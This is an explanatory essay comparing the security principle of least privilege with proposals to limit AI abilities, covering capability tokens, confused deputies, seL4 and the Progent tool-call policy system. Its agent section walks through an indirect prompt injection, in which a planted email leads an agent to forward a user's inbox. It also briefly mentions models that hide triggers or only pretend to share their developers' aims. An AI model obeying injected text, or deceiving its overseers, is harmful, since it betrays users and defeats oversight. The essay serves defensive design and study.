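# The principle of least privilege applied to AI capability

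## Least privilege and the proposal for minimal AI cognition

The principle of least privilege is a rule for designing secure computer systems. It requires that every program and user have only the access needed for the current job. An account for making backups, for example, can run the backup software but cannot install other software. Security engineers have taught the rule since the 1970s. More recently, several people who work on AI safety have proposed a similar rule for AI systems. Besides the files and tools a system can reach, they would limit what it knows, what it can do, or what kinds of thinking it carries out. One such proposal, the minimality principle, is that the first very powerful AI anyone builds should do its work with the least dangerous thinking that suffices.

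The proposal for minimal AI cognition sounds similar to the principle of least privilege. Whether the reasoning behind least privilege also applies to the proposal depends on how closely an ability in a trained model resembles a permission in an operating system.

### The security rule

The standard statement of the principle comes from Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, where they wrote that programs and users should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Jerome Saltzer had published nearly the same sentence a year earlier in an account of Multics, an early computer system that many people could use at once. A privilege here is a specific action that the system lets someone take, such as reading a particular file or starting a particular program.

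In one of their examples, an airline reservation agent can make or cancel a booking for a passenger whose name the agent supplies. A boarding agent can also print the whole passenger list for the flights they are responsible for. The airline may want to keep the list from the reservation agent so that police requests for it reach the right level of management. The reservation agent doesn't need the list to do the job, so withholding it doesn't imply any suspicion.

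Saltzer and Schroeder gave three reasons for the rule. It limits the harm from an accident or error, because a faulty program can damage only what it can reach. It reduces interactions among privileged programs to those needed for correct operation, which makes unintended or improper uses of a privilege less likely. It also shortens investigations, because someone who suspects misuse of a privilege needs to audit only the programs that hold it. They added that where a system can have internal barriers, or "firewalls", the rule gives the designer a basis for deciding where to put them. Their example from outside computing was the military need-to-know rule, under which even a cleared person sees only the information that a particular duty requires.

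Outside attackers hardly appear in this list, but they come first in more recent advice. According to *Principle of least privilege*, a page of official guidance from New Zealand's NCSC, the rule limits what an attacker can do after taking over someone's account.

Saltzer and Schroeder thought that nobody knew how to build a system without flaws. Security is a negative requirement (no unauthorised use, by any route), so proving that a system meets it would require foreseeing every possible threat. Test break-ins on many general-purpose systems had all succeeded. For want of anything better, Saltzer and Schroeder offered eight design principles, including least privilege. They described these as warnings rather than absolute rules, meaning that a design that breaks one deserves a careful second look. Least privilege can be applied without a list of possible failures, so it is most useful against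 failures that nobody has thought of. This feature, more than any other, has attracted people in AI safety to the principle.

However, least privilege requires a mechanism that can separate one object from another and refuse access to the first while allowing access to the second. Saltzer and Schroeder's remark about firewalls is conditional on such a mechanism. They pictured a wall around each object, with a door in the wall and a guard at the door. Least privilege determines who may go through each door. Designers still have to build the doors, and in a conventional computer they know how to do it.

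### The minimality principle

Eliezer Yudkowsky makes the AI proposal in *Minimality principle*, a short wiki entry he last edited in October 2017. He also calls the idea the "Principle of Least Everything". Yudkowsky is a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the earliest writers on the danger of losing control of advanced AI.

The proposal addresses a narrow scenario in which someone is about to build the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can reason across the whole range of human subjects. Other developers are close behind, and Yudkowsky supposes that one of their systems would destroy the world within about six months unless something prevents it. The first system's only job is therefore to prevent this. Alignment researchers call an action on that scale a pivotal act.

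Yudkowsky's premise is that in this setting a marginally more powerful AI is marginally more dangerous. Every increase in power then adds danger, so any power beyond what the pivotal act needs is an unnecessary risk. If danger began only above some threshold, the builders could add power freely until they came near it. The system still needs enough power to perform the act, because otherwise later systems would go unchecked. Yudkowsky asserts the premise without arguing for it in the entry, but it is at least plausible for a system whose builders do not yet know how to make it safe.

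The minimality principle applies first to the choice of plan. For Yudkowsky, the least dangerous plan is the one that demands the least dangerous cognition from the AI carrying it out, rather than the one with the fewest steps that look physically risky. Suppose one plan has the AI design an alarming machine, which requires it to think only about chemistry and mechanics. Another has the AI only talk to people, but succeeds because the AI predicts them very well. That requires detailed models of human minds, which Yudkowsky has elsewhere put off limits for such a system. By the minimality principle, the plan with the machine could be safer.

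The same reasoning applies to individual thoughts inside the system. If a class of thought is dangerous but sometimes necessary, the AI should have as few thoughts of that class as it can. Yudkowsky's example is searching every domain at once for ways to reach a goal. If the AI searches only within engineering to solve an engineering problem, it will find engineering solutions, but a search across all domains might find one that relies on the operators' psychology. He therefore suggests a design in which most routine operations search one domain, and wider searches are rare and visible to the programmers. Each wide search would need "positive permission", and the operators would validate its results before the system continued.

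Yudkowsky's rule resembles Saltzer and Schroeder's, but the two minimise different quantities. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted the smallest set of privileges, and removing a privilege from a set plainly makes it smaller. Yudkowsky wants the least danger, which requires ranking kinds of thought by how dangerous they are, and he supplies one example but no scale. The source of harm also differs, because an unneeded permission does no harm until a program uses it badly, whereas Yudkowsky treats a wide search as a dangerous event in itself.

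Arbital's *Minimality principle* page, which carries the same text, is listed under "Principles in AI alignment", a category for very general design goals that lie behind many specific proposals, so it would be unfair to expect a finished design. Yudkowsky names a few of these proposals, and he later spelled some of them out in fiction. *corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan* reproduces a passage in which an invented civilisation, dath ilan, describes how it would build a limited AI in a hurry. (Corrigibility is an AI's readiness to let people correct it or switch it off.) *Jan Kulveit's corrigibility thoughts distilled*, a commentary on the same framing, traces that framing to Yudkowsky's story *mad investor chaos and the woman of asmodeus*.

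Several items on the dath ilan list put flesh on "least everything":

- Taskishness: the AI gets a task with bounds on space, time, knowledge and effort. The cautionary tale is the animated broom whose master orders it to fill a cauldron, without saying for how long the cauldron must stay full or how certain is certain enough, and who ends up with a flooded workshop.
- Mild optimisation: no part of the AI looks for the best solution. It looks for an adequate one and then stops.
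- Domaining: the AI works out only what it needs to know to understand its task, and as far as possible thinks about separate subjects separately. This is close to need-to-know.
- Whitelisting: boundaries inside the system rule things in and do not try to rule things out, as in the security engineer's default-deny, which refuses everything that is not on a list.

The list also allows some parts of an AI to think more than others. A component that answers yes-or-no safety questions, such as whether a one-day plan will have effects over the next year, may have somewhat more cognitive power than the component that makes the plan, provided its answers do not shape the plan. A security engineer would divide up a large program in much the same way. Yudkowsky does not explain, in either the entry or the story, what would keep a search inside its domain if the system had learned its domains for itself.

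### Two meanings of "capability"

Computer security and AI research use the word "capability" for different things. In security, it can mean an unforgeable ticket that proves the presenter's right to access the object named on it, which is the definition in Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary. For example, a program can open the payroll file only if it holds the ticket for that file. The unambiguous name for such a ticket is "capability token".

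In AI, a "capability" is an ability a model has because of what it has learned, not a permission someone has granted it. *No More, No Less* (Rauba, Seputis and colleagues, 2026) opens with an example from a study of biological attacks, in which a language model gave simple instructions for growing *Yersinia pestis*, the bacterium that causes plague.

In *Deep Forgetting & Unlearning for Safely-Scoped LLMs*, Stephen Casper (scasper, 2023) sorts abilities into facts (the ingredients of a weapon), tendencies (being manipulative) and skills (writing certain kinds of code). Casper added skills after a reader, Thomas Kwa, objected that GPT-4's knowledge of programming is more than a set of facts.

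### How a language model gets its abilities

A language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for combining them with a piece of text. One run of the procedure is called a forward pass. The text is split into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and each token is converted into a string of numbers. Successive layers of arithmetic use the weights to transform these numbers into a probability for every token that might come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the procedure again. Developers produce the weights through training rather than writing them by hand. In pretraining, they start with random weights and feed in huge amounts of text, mostly from the internet. After each batch, they adjust the weights slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable. The weights can come to encode anything that improves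 the prediction, including grammar, organic chemistry and the way people lie.

A newly pretrained model does little except continue text. Delcourt, Baek and colleagues recall in *Scoping LLMs* (2025) that early models often responded to a question with more questions of the same sort. Developers therefore fine-tune the pretrained model, further adjusting the same weights by training on pairs of instructions and good responses or by rewarding the answers that human raters prefer.

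The comparison with permissions depends a good deal on how deeply fine-tuning changes a model. Based on the research available in 2023, scasper likened fine-tuning to a "thin wrapper" around general mechanisms already built in pretraining. On this view, it changes what a model tends to do but removes little of what it can do. Rauba and colleagues likewise hold that an unwanted ability remains in the weights after safety training and output filtering, and that some prompt may trigger it. However, heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news story on that year's International AI Safety Report, attributes recent gains in ability increasingly to refinement after the main training, so the later stages now build skills as well as shape behavior. An operating system records who may open the payroll file, but neither stage of training produces a list of the model's abilities, so developers have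 to look for them by testing.

### Who has drawn the comparison, and why

Yudkowsky never mentions computer security in his entry; the nickname and the phrase "positive permission" are the closest he comes to it. The danger he has in mind is the AI's own thinking.

Casper does not use the words "least privilege" either, but he argues for the same rule. He writes that an advanced AI in a high-stakes setting should know what its intended application requires "and nothing more". He accepts that many useful systems need broad abilities, but a program that makes pictures from descriptions can be useful without being able to produce fake pornography of real people. Developers can limit a model through passive scoping, which suppresses everything except the wanted task, or active scoping, which removes particular unwanted abilities. His main reason, which would have been familiar in 1975, is that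 testing before release will miss some failures, such as those caused by hidden triggers planted by an attacker, uses nobody foresaw, and models that only pretend to share their developers' aims. A model that lacks abilities outside its job has fewer ways to fail, including ways nobody has anticipated.

Hernandez's MIT thesis of May 2025, *On Passive-Scoping as a method for Large Language Model Robustness to Jailbreaks*, made the link to security explicit. Hernandez observes that developers mostly restrict the attacks and unwanted abilities they already know about, and that they cannot anticipate the rest. Information security uses least privilege to cope with unknown threats. Under the same principle, AI developers would specify the knowledge and abilities a system should keep and restrict all others by default. Hernandez argues that this would help against both jailbreaks, which are prompts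 designed to get around a model's safety training, and loss of control over the AI.

Delcourt, Hernandez and colleagues have the more everyday aim of keeping a company's AI assistant to the company's business. They point out that there is no general agreement on everything an AI should refuse to do, so an organisation does better to start from its own mission and block what falls outside it.

Two other groups applied the principle to the mathematics of machine learning. In *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning*, Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues (2024) focused on privacy, so that a person who sends a photograph to prove their identity does not also disclose their race. They warned that applying the principle outside security is "not trivial", because one must first divide learning into separate privileges. Rauba and colleagues want to limit the computation a model can use on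 each request, to guard against the few malicious people among more than a billion users.

Yudkowsky distrusts the AI, Rauba and colleagues distrust the user, and Stadler and colleagues distrust the company that runs the service. A limit that protects against one of these parties may do nothing against another. For example, removing all information about race from a photograph's encoding protects the person in the photograph, but it wouldn't stop an AI from carrying out harmful plans of its own.

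All of them, though, need some way to separate the abilities of a learned system, control access to them and check that access. Would a developer grant or withhold facts, skills, kinds of search, or shares of the network's computation? How can anyone tell which abilities a task needs before the system has done it? If developers withhold one ability, do related abilities remain, and if they remove it after training, does it stay removed? Can the company running a model lower its abilities for one request and restore them for the next? Who or what checks access, at a point the model cannot bypass?

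## How computer systems grant and limit authority

In an ordinary computer, the operating system does this separating and checking. To reach the disk, the network or another program's memory, a program has to send a request to the kernel, the innermost part of the operating system. The hardware blocks attempts to bypass the kernel. Security engineers call such an unavoidable check mediation. To decide on a request, the kernel needs a record of who may do what, and there are two main ways to keep one.

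### Lists and tokens

An access control list is attached to an object, such as a file, and lists who may use it and what each of them may do. *Descriptor-Based Protection Systems*, the second part of Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial, follows a request through such a system. A program tries to write to a segment of memory. The processor keeps the identity of the user accountable for the program in a protected register, and sends it to the memory system with the request. The memory system finds that user on the segment's list and performs the write only if the user's entry permits writing. Knowing or sharing the segment's address does not grant access to it.

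With capability tokens, the program carries the record instead, and the kernel only has to check that the program holds a token for the object. The scheme fails if programs can make their own tokens. To prevent this, Saltzer and Schroeder's example adds a bit to every word of memory. If the bit is on, the word is a token. A special instruction can store a token that the processor already holds and switch the bit on. Every ordinary write switches the bit off, so a program that writes the same digits as a token gets only a number.

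Both schemes can record the same permissions. In a table with a row for each program and a column for each object, an access control list is one column and a program's collection of tokens is one row. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) argued that this table had misled people into thinking the two schemes were equivalent, because it doesn't show how its entries change.

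Lists make access easier to manage because an owner can read the list to see who has access and delete a name to end it. Suppose instead that a user, Doe, gives a colleague, Smith, a simple token for a segment and then remembers that the segment contains something confidential. As Saltzer and Schroeder explained, Doe cannot disable Smith's token or stop Smith from copying it to others. To find out who now has access, Doe would have to search every segment in the system for copies. They thought it best to confine freely copied tokens to the lowest layer of a system and use lists above them. In one version, the system checks a segment's list when the segment is first used, then loads a token into a hidden register so that later uses are fast. Deleting a name from the list therefore does not affect a program that is already running with the token loaded.

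Tokens, however, can grant authority much more narrowly than lists. A list has to name its users in advance, so administrators list people's accounts, not each run of each program. Miller and colleagues knew of no list-based system that treated individual running programs separately. Any program a person starts therefore runs with all of that person's permissions. *Paradigm Regained*, a paper by Miller and Shapiro from the same year, uses the card game Solitaire as an example. The game needs to draw in its window, receive clicks and perhaps save a game. On the widely used operating systems of the time, it could also read the player's email and sell the interesting parts on eBay without breaking any of the system's rules.

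### Copying a file in two ways

Miller and Shapiro showed that the authority a program needs depends on how it receives its instructions. On Unix, a user can copy a file by typing `cp foo.txt bar.txt`. The shell, which is the program that reads typed commands, starts the copying program `cp` and passes it the names "foo.txt" and "bar.txt" as strings of characters. `cp` must then open the files through the kernel, which allows or refuses access according to the account `cp` is running under. The user might have typed any two names, so `cp` must be able to open any file that the user can open. When files are passed by name in this way, the least authority that lets `cp` do its job is all of the user's authority over files.

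A user can also copy `foo.txt` to `bar.txt` by typing `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`. Because of the two angle brackets, the shell opens the files itself before it starts `cat`. It then passes `cat` two file descriptors, which are numbers that stand for open files, one for reading and one for writing. `cat` copies from one to the other without needing to know the files' names or open anything. In practice Unix still runs `cat` with the user's full access, but `cat` could do this job with only the two descriptors. A file descriptor is nearly a capability token, since it both identifies a file and conveys the right to use it, and it belongs to one running program.

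The task is the same in both cases, but the smallest sufficient set of privileges covers every file the user owns in one and only two open files in the other. That set therefore depends on how the request reaches the program as well as on the task. A designer who wants to reduce a program's privileges may first have to change how programs call one another.

### Permission and authority

The word "privilege" covers both permission and authority. A permission is a direct right to perform an operation on an object, and the system records and checks this right. A program's authority is all the effects it can cause, either directly by permission or indirectly through other programs.

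Alan Karp gave a simple example of the difference between permission and authority in *Permity*, a mailing-list discussion that David Nicol began in August 2026. The text of a home page sits in a file that only the administrator and the web server have permission to read. When a visitor requests the page, the server reads the file and sends back the contents. The visitor therefore has the authority to see what is in the file without having permission to read it, so someone who looked only at permissions might wrongly think the file a good place to keep secrets. If a programmer changes what the server does with requests, the visitor's authority changes even though every permission stays the same.

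Permissions are often too coarse to match the authority someone means to give. Another participant, Rob Meijer, compared this to lending a car. The borrower can drive to the hospital, as the owner intended, but can also drive into a canal. The owner has no technical way to limit the borrower to sensible trips.

Miller and Shapiro found it unclear whether Saltzer and Schroeder meant least permission or least authority, and considered the difference "enormous". The 1975 wording fits either meaning. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary defines a permission as a particular form of allowed access, such as reading as opposed to writing, but has no entry for "privilege" or "authority". The phrase "the least set of privileges" sounds like a list of permissions with the unneeded ones removed.

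An earlier two-page memo, *The "Principle of Least Privilege" and Multics* (Saltzer, 1973), leans towards authority because it deals with what programs can do to one another, which the hardware's record of permissions does not show. It credits the principle to David J. Edwards of the US National Security Agency. Saltzer wanted designers to rule out even potential connections between programs where the job did not need them. In his example, a program in the language PL/I can normally reach only the variables it declares, but if one of those variables is a pointer, which holds a memory address, the program can reach any data in the same protected layer of the system. An auditor who wants to be sure of one important table then has to read every program in the layer that uses pointers.

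A designer who minimises only permissions can deny a website visitor access to the home-page file while the web server still gives out the file's contents. Miller and Shapiro therefore preferred the term "principle of least authority". Minimising authority is harder than minimising permissions, because working out a program's authority requires knowing how the programs around it behave.

### The confused deputy

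The best-known failure of this kind happened at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers in the 1970s. Hardy described it in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), with a few details changed. Customers used a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on which language features people used and wrote them to a file called STAT in a system directory, so the staff gave it a licence to write to files in that directory.

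The company kept its billing records in the same directory, in a file called BILL. One customer learned the file's name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The operating system let the compiler open BILL for writing because the compiler had a licence for the directory, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

Hardy could not find a faulty line in the compiler. The code for debugging output was correct when written and became wrong when the staff granted the licence. None of the obvious repairs worked well. If the compiler refused to write to other directories, it would break a useful feature. If it refused this particular directory, it would turn away people who had a right to write there. A check for the name BILL would protect only one of several sensitive files. Tymshare's engineers added a way for the compiler to declare which of its two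 sources of authority it was using, but some applications soon needed more than two. When Hardy last wrote out the conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

He traced the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, the customer who ran it and its licence, with no way to keep them apart. Miller and colleagues call this kind of authority ambient, meaning that a program exercises it without selecting it. The compiler supplied a name, and the system allowed the request if any of the compiler's authority permitted it.

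With tokens, the customer gives the compiler a token for the debugging output file, and the compiler uses its own token to write statistics to STAT. A customer who has no token for BILL can't direct the compiler to write to it, because the only way to indicate a file is to hand over the right to use it. Miller and colleagues named this property "no designation without authority".

The developers of seL4, a kernel built on capability tokens, consider the confused deputy decisive because, according to their seL4 white paper, access control lists cannot solve it. Rajani, Garg and Rezk proved for a small programming language, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, that tokens solve only part of the problem. They define a program as free of confused-deputy attacks if, for every protected location an attacker would like to change, either the attacker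 has no influence over the value that ends up there or the attacker could have written that value directly. The Tymshare customer chose the location, which tokens prevent. Tokens do not help when the deputy rightly holds a token for the location and copies in a value that the attacker controls. A website that puts a visitor's text into a database command can fail in this way.

Rajani and colleagues also found that tokens are enough when neither the deputy's code nor the computer's starting memory contains a write token for any protected location that the attacker wants to change. They say this restriction makes the language useless for almost every practical purpose, since a deputy is useful because it can do things its callers cannot. AI agents that read strangers' text and have their owners' access are also deputies, and much of what can mislead them arrives as ordinary text.

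### Access only from existing access

Token systems can give strong guarantees because they restrict how programs get tokens. In Miller and Shapiro's model, a program can affect another program or use a file only by sending a message along a token it holds. It may have had the token from the start, received it in a message, or obtained it by creating the program or file. Program A can give program B a token for a file only if A already has tokens for both B and the file. Miller and Shapiro summarize this as "only connectivity begets connectivity". If no chain of tokens joins two groups of programs, and nobody outside holds tokens for both, nothing the programs do can join them.

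This gives an answer to the question Lampson (1973) raised in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* of how a customer can run a borrowed program on private data and be sure that it doesn't send the data to its author. Miller and Shapiro compare the situation to buying a pocket calculator before wireless. The buyer might doubt the arithmetic, but could see that no wires came out of the box. In software, the author supplies only code. The customer starts a fresh copy of it and provides every token that it begins with, so the customer doesn't have to read the code.

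This way of limiting a program works only if the customer starts the program. If the author offers a copy that is already running, the customer cannot tell what it is connected to. Miller and Shapiro conclude more generally that one can limit what one newly gives a program one does not control, but cannot take away what it had before. Someone who needs a program to lack certain rights has to make that a condition of letting it in.

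The rule also leads to a way to take back a token, which seemed impossible for Doe. David Redell described this method in his 1974 doctoral thesis. For example, program A might want to lend a file to program B.

1. A creates a small forwarding object and puts its own token for the file inside.
2. A gives B a token for the forwarding object, and keeps a second token that can switch the forwarding off.
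3. When B sends a message to the forwarding object, the object passes it on to the file, so B can work as if it had the file itself.
4. To end the loan, A uses the second token. The forwarding object drops its reference to the file, and B's token now leads nowhere.

If B has given its token to program C, C loses access as well. A similar object could pass on requests to read and ignore requests to write. None of this recovers what B has already read and copied.

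Researchers nevertheless claimed for decades that token systems could not revoke access. Miller and Shapiro blamed this on confusing permission with authority. B never had permission to use the file, only permission to use the forwarding object, and it keeps that permission even after it can no longer reach the file. An analyst who considers only permissions therefore sees no change. A security officer who listed everyone with permission to use a compromised file would also miss B, even while the loan lasted.

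### Limits that hold for any program

Miller and Shapiro distinguish two ways to work out how far a program's authority could extend. An analyst can look only at the arrangement of tokens and assume that every program will do anything its tokens allow. This reliably rules out some kinds of access but shows only that the rest might be possible. For instance, the analyst must assume that the forwarding object might give B the token for the file itself. An analyst who knows that the forwarding object contains only a few lines of code, and that none of them does this, can set a tighter limit, but that limit depends on the code being what the analyst thinks it is.

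The more cautious kind of limit can be set without knowing anything about the program it restrains, and engineers have proved such limits for real systems. *seL4 Enforces Integrity* gives computer-checked proofs of two theorems about the seL4 kernel. One sets an upper bound on what a component can write to, and the other on how its authority can spread. Both follow from the access policy and facts about the kernel, "without the need to consult the code of the component". The component can even be a whole Linux system, with millions of lines of code, too many to verify in practice. *seL4 from general purpose to proof information flow enforcement* later added a proof about information flow.

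Sewell and colleagues' running example was a device that connects a terminal to one of two networks with different levels of secrecy. Its router is a large, untrusted copy of Linux, and the theorems guarantee that it stays within its limits. A small manager program starts each router and connects it to the right network, so the manager needs access to both networks. The theorems give no such guarantee for the manager, because the policy gives it enough authority to undo the separation, so someone has to check its code by other means. Least privilege has made the part of the system that needs trust much smaller but has not eliminated it.

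The seL4 developers' white paper describes a trial on an autonomous Boeing helicopter, in a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Professional attackers easily broke into the original Linux-based system. Engineers then moved it onto seL4 in stages, until only the camera software ran on Linux and the critical parts ran as separate components. The attackers had full control of the remaining Linux system but could not get out of it. The team was confident enough to demonstrate an attack in flight.

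The white paper lists three assumptions behind such results: the hardware works as expected, the formal specification means what people think it means, and the software that checked the proofs is correct. The developers worry least about the third. If all three hold, the kernel allows a program only what its tokens permit, however clever the program is.

### Knowledge and covert channels

The guarantees do not extend to information that a program can produce for itself. In Miller and Shapiro's model, a program needs a token to use a file or a device, but not to use a number, which is "knowledge limited rather than permission limited". A program can use any number it can work out, whether that is 3 or somebody's private encryption key. The kernel can refuse to open the file that contains the key, but it cannot prevent a calculation that produces the same digits, or stop a program from inferring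 a withheld fact from others it has. Secret keys are safe because finding them takes too much computation, so their protection depends on an accurate estimate of what an attacker can compute.

In some systems, such as Amoeba, a token is ordinary data, a string of bits that works for anyone who has it. Miller and colleagues call these password capability systems. A program can send a token wherever it can send data, and can use any token whose bits it guesses. Most token systems avoid this by having the kernel or the programming language store tokens separately from data.

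The model also omits covert channels, which send information through mechanisms not designed for the purpose. Shmatikov's lecture slides, *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, list system load, locks and power consumption as examples. A confined program might alternate between heavy calculation and idleness. A second program, whose own work slows when the processor is busy, can time that work and read the fast and slow periods as ones and zeros, even though no token connects the two programs. Miller and Shapiro left such channels out because they were analysing models, not machines. The seL4 proofs rule out covert channels that use storage, but according to the white paper they do not yet cover timing channels, which attacks such as Spectre exploit. An able program may find a channel that the kernel's designers did not think to model.

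Ability also matters within the modelled limits. A strong program can do more than a weak one with the same tokens. It might recover a password from files it is allowed to read, or discover, as the Tymshare customer did, a request that makes a trusted program do damage. The kernel permits every operation in both cases. Any limit that depends on other programs behaving correctly is also weaker against a caller that is good at finding their flaws. Such a caller has far more to exploit in a large web server than in a forwarding object a few lines long.

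People are the hardest intermediaries to account for. Miller and Shapiro treat a human user as, in effect, one more participant in the network of tokens, but an analyst cannot predict a person's behaviour from a few lines of code. A program whose only permission is to show text to one person looks tightly restricted on any diagram of tokens, but what it can cause depends on what that person can do and how well the program predicts their reactions. Yudkowsky had this worry about an AI that succeeds only by talking to people, and removing its other permissions would not address it.

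## Limiting the tools and data an AI agent can reach

A language model on its own only produces text. To make an agent, developers connect the model to tools, such as an email client, a payment service or a command line, and run it in a loop. The user states a task, and the model writes either a final answer or a tool call. A tool call is the name of a tool with its arguments, such as "search emails" with the name of a sender. Ordinary software carries out the call and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. The loop continues until the model writes a final answer or reaches a step limit.

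Shi, He and colleagues observe in *Progent* (2025) that an agent affects the outside world only through tool calls. The software that carries out these calls can also refuse them, much as a kernel can refuse to open a file. Tools, files, passwords and network connections are separate, named objects, so a developer can withhold any one of them without knowing anything about the model's internals. Least privilege applies to agents almost unchanged at this level, and some of its oldest difficulties apply too.

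### Instructions from strangers

Shi and colleagues give an example in which a user asks an agent to do the jobs on a to-do list that arrived by email. The jobs are to summarise the user's recent emails and post the summary to the user's account on Slack, a workplace messaging service. One of those emails comes from an attacker and contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to an outside address. The agent forwards the inbox and then posts the summary as planned, so the user sees a finished job and may never learn of the theft.

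Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. The agent is a confused deputy, like the Tymshare compiler that overwrote the billing file. The attacker has no permission to read the inbox, but the agent has the user's permission, so the attacker only needs to put text where the agent will read it. The agent is worse off than the compiler in one respect, because a language model receives the user's request, the to-do list and the attacker's email as one run of text, whereas the compiler received its program and its customers' file names separately.

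*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) attributes nearly all attacks on agents' tools to tool results entering the model's planning without a label showing how far to trust them. Tools can also corrupt one another through the text they share. The survey cites work in which a malicious tool poisoned other tools' output, with a vulnerability rate of 75% in toolchains built on two popular frameworks, LangChain and LlamaIndex.

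The legitimate request for more access and the malicious one both arrive by email. Telling the agent to ignore any instruction it finds in an email would not solve the problem, because the agent would also ignore the to-do list, which was an email the user wanted it to follow.

### Permissions for paying one invoice

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes five levels at which a developer has to set an agent's privileges: the list of tools the agent can see, whether the current step needs a given tool, the arguments of each call, how much of a tool's output goes back to the model, and how much authority the agent can pass to a sub-agent. Developers often set only the first, and they give the agent a generous list of tools because its ability to improvise makes it useful.

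A small task shows how much the other levels matter. Suppose a user writes, "Pay the invoice that the plumber emailed me this week, as long as it's under £500." The plumber is already a saved payee at the user's bank.

| Step | Permission needed | What the agent can do without |
|---|---|---|
| Find the email | Search messages from the plumber's address over the past seven days | The rest of the mailbox; sending, forwarding or deleting mail |
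| Read the invoice | Open the attachment to that message | All other files |
| Look up the account | Read the plumber's entry among the saved payees | Adding or changing payees |
| Pay | Make one transfer to that account, of less than £500 | Other recipients, larger sums, a second transfer |
| Report back | Send a message to the user | Messages to anyone else |

An agent that logs in to the user's mail and bank with the user's own passwords holds everything in the right-hand column as well.

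Removing the third step, the lookup of the plumber's account number, would leave the agent with fewer permissions but give an attacker more authority. The agent could take the account number from the invoice instead, but the payment rule would then have to allow whatever account the invoice named, and anyone who could forge an invoice could choose where the money went. With the lookup in place, a forger can at worst cause the user to pay the real plumber too much.

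How the user makes the request also affects how much access the agent needs, as it did with the two Unix commands for copying a file. If the user gives the agent the invoice, the agent doesn't need to search the mailbox. If a separate sub-agent reads the attachment, it can return the amount and invoice number without having access to the bank.

An attacker could exploit even the strict version, because a forged invoice for £480 would pass every check in the table. Rajani and colleagues found the same gap in token systems.

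### Progent

Progent is a program that intercepts every call an agent makes to its tools and checks it against rules written for the task. In its threat model, the user's request is trusted, but anything the agent reads afterwards is not. The attacker can control any tool's output, but can't change the agent's model or the developer's standing instructions to it.

Each rule names a tool, allows or forbids calls to it, and sets conditions on the arguments. The conditions can require an argument to equal an exact value, be a number below some limit, appear in a list or match a text pattern. For the plumber, one rule would allow a transfer when the recipient equals the saved account and the amount is below 500. When the agent makes a call, Progent looks up the rules for that tool and checks the forbidding ones first. If none applies, it looks for a rule that allows the call and refuses the call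 if it finds none, an approach known as default-deny. By default the agent then receives a message explaining the refusal, so it can try another way to finish the job. No language model takes part in the check, and the same call under the same rules always gets the same result.

The rules compare the arguments of a single call with fixed values, so they cannot limit how many times a call is made. A rule that allows a £480 payment to the plumber would also allow a second one. Enforcing the table's limit of one transfer would require another mechanism, perhaps at the bank.

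Writing rules by hand for every request would be impractical, so Progent has a language model write them. Before the agent starts, this model drafts an initial policy from the user's request and the available tools. In the to-do-list example, that policy allows only a search for the one email. The agent then learns that it has to read recent mail and post to Slack, so the policy must be expanded to allow both. But the information that justifies the expansion comes from an email, which an attacker might have written.

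Progent handles this by sorting policy changes into two kinds. If the proposed policy allows only tool calls that the current policy already allows, the change is a narrowing and takes effect at once. Any other change is an expansion and needs approval. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether logical conditions can all be true together, compares the two policies, so the answer doesn't depend on a language model's judgement.

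In the example the policy changes as follows:

1. The agent reads the to-do list. The policy-writing model proposes allowing the mail-reading and Slack tools. The solver classes this as an expansion, and someone approves it.
2. The agent looks up the user's Slack name. The model proposes allowing Slack messages only to that name, which is a narrowing and takes effect automatically.
3. The agent reads the attacker's email. If the policy-writing model falls for it and proposes allowing outgoing mail, the solver finds an expansion, and the approver can refuse.

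As a further precaution, the policy-writing model first decides, without seeing what a call returned, whether that call could justify any update. The resulting guarantee, which Shi and colleagues call monotonic confinement, is that the set of allowed calls can only shrink between approvals.

The guarantee covers only the size of the set of allowed calls, so a smaller set can still allow the wrong ones. Suppose the plumber were not a saved payee and the first policy let the agent pay anyone. A forged invoice might lead the policy-writing model to restrict payments to the forger's account. The solver would accept that change without anyone's approval, because the first policy already allowed paying the forger.

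Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two collections of tasks with planted attacks. AgentDojo covers banking, Slack, travel and office work, and ASB covers ten other scenarios. GPT-4o acted as the agent and also wrote the policies. On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded with no defence and 1.0% with Progent. On ASB, Progent lowered the success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agent completed about as many of its ordinary tasks with Progent as without it. Three programs for detecting injected text did poorly on AgentDojo, missing attacks and raising false alarms.

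In these main tests, the approver accepted every expansion, to simulate a careless user. Monotonic confinement has no effect when every request for more access succeeds, so the fall to 1.0% came from the rules GPT-4o wrote and the strict checking of calls against them. Most of the protection came from the first policy, which was written before the agent had read anything untrusted. With that policy frozen, attacks succeeded 2.5% of the time. Refusing all expansions gave better security than accepting them all, and the rate fell to zero when a person reviewed the first policy and each expansion. Only 6% of updates on AgentDojo were expansions, so the reviewer's workload was manageable, though it might not be for someone overseeing twenty agents.

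Progent also helped models that already resisted prompt injection. Attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded 6.8% of the time with no defence and 0.5% with Progent. All of these models are old by late 2026 standards, and the figures are little guide to what a much stronger agent would do with the tool calls Progent still allows.

Most of the failures on ASB involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools and seemed relevant to the task. Shi and colleagues doubt that a person could have told the two kinds apart without knowing in advance which tools to trust. Rules written by hand with that knowledge stopped all the attacks.

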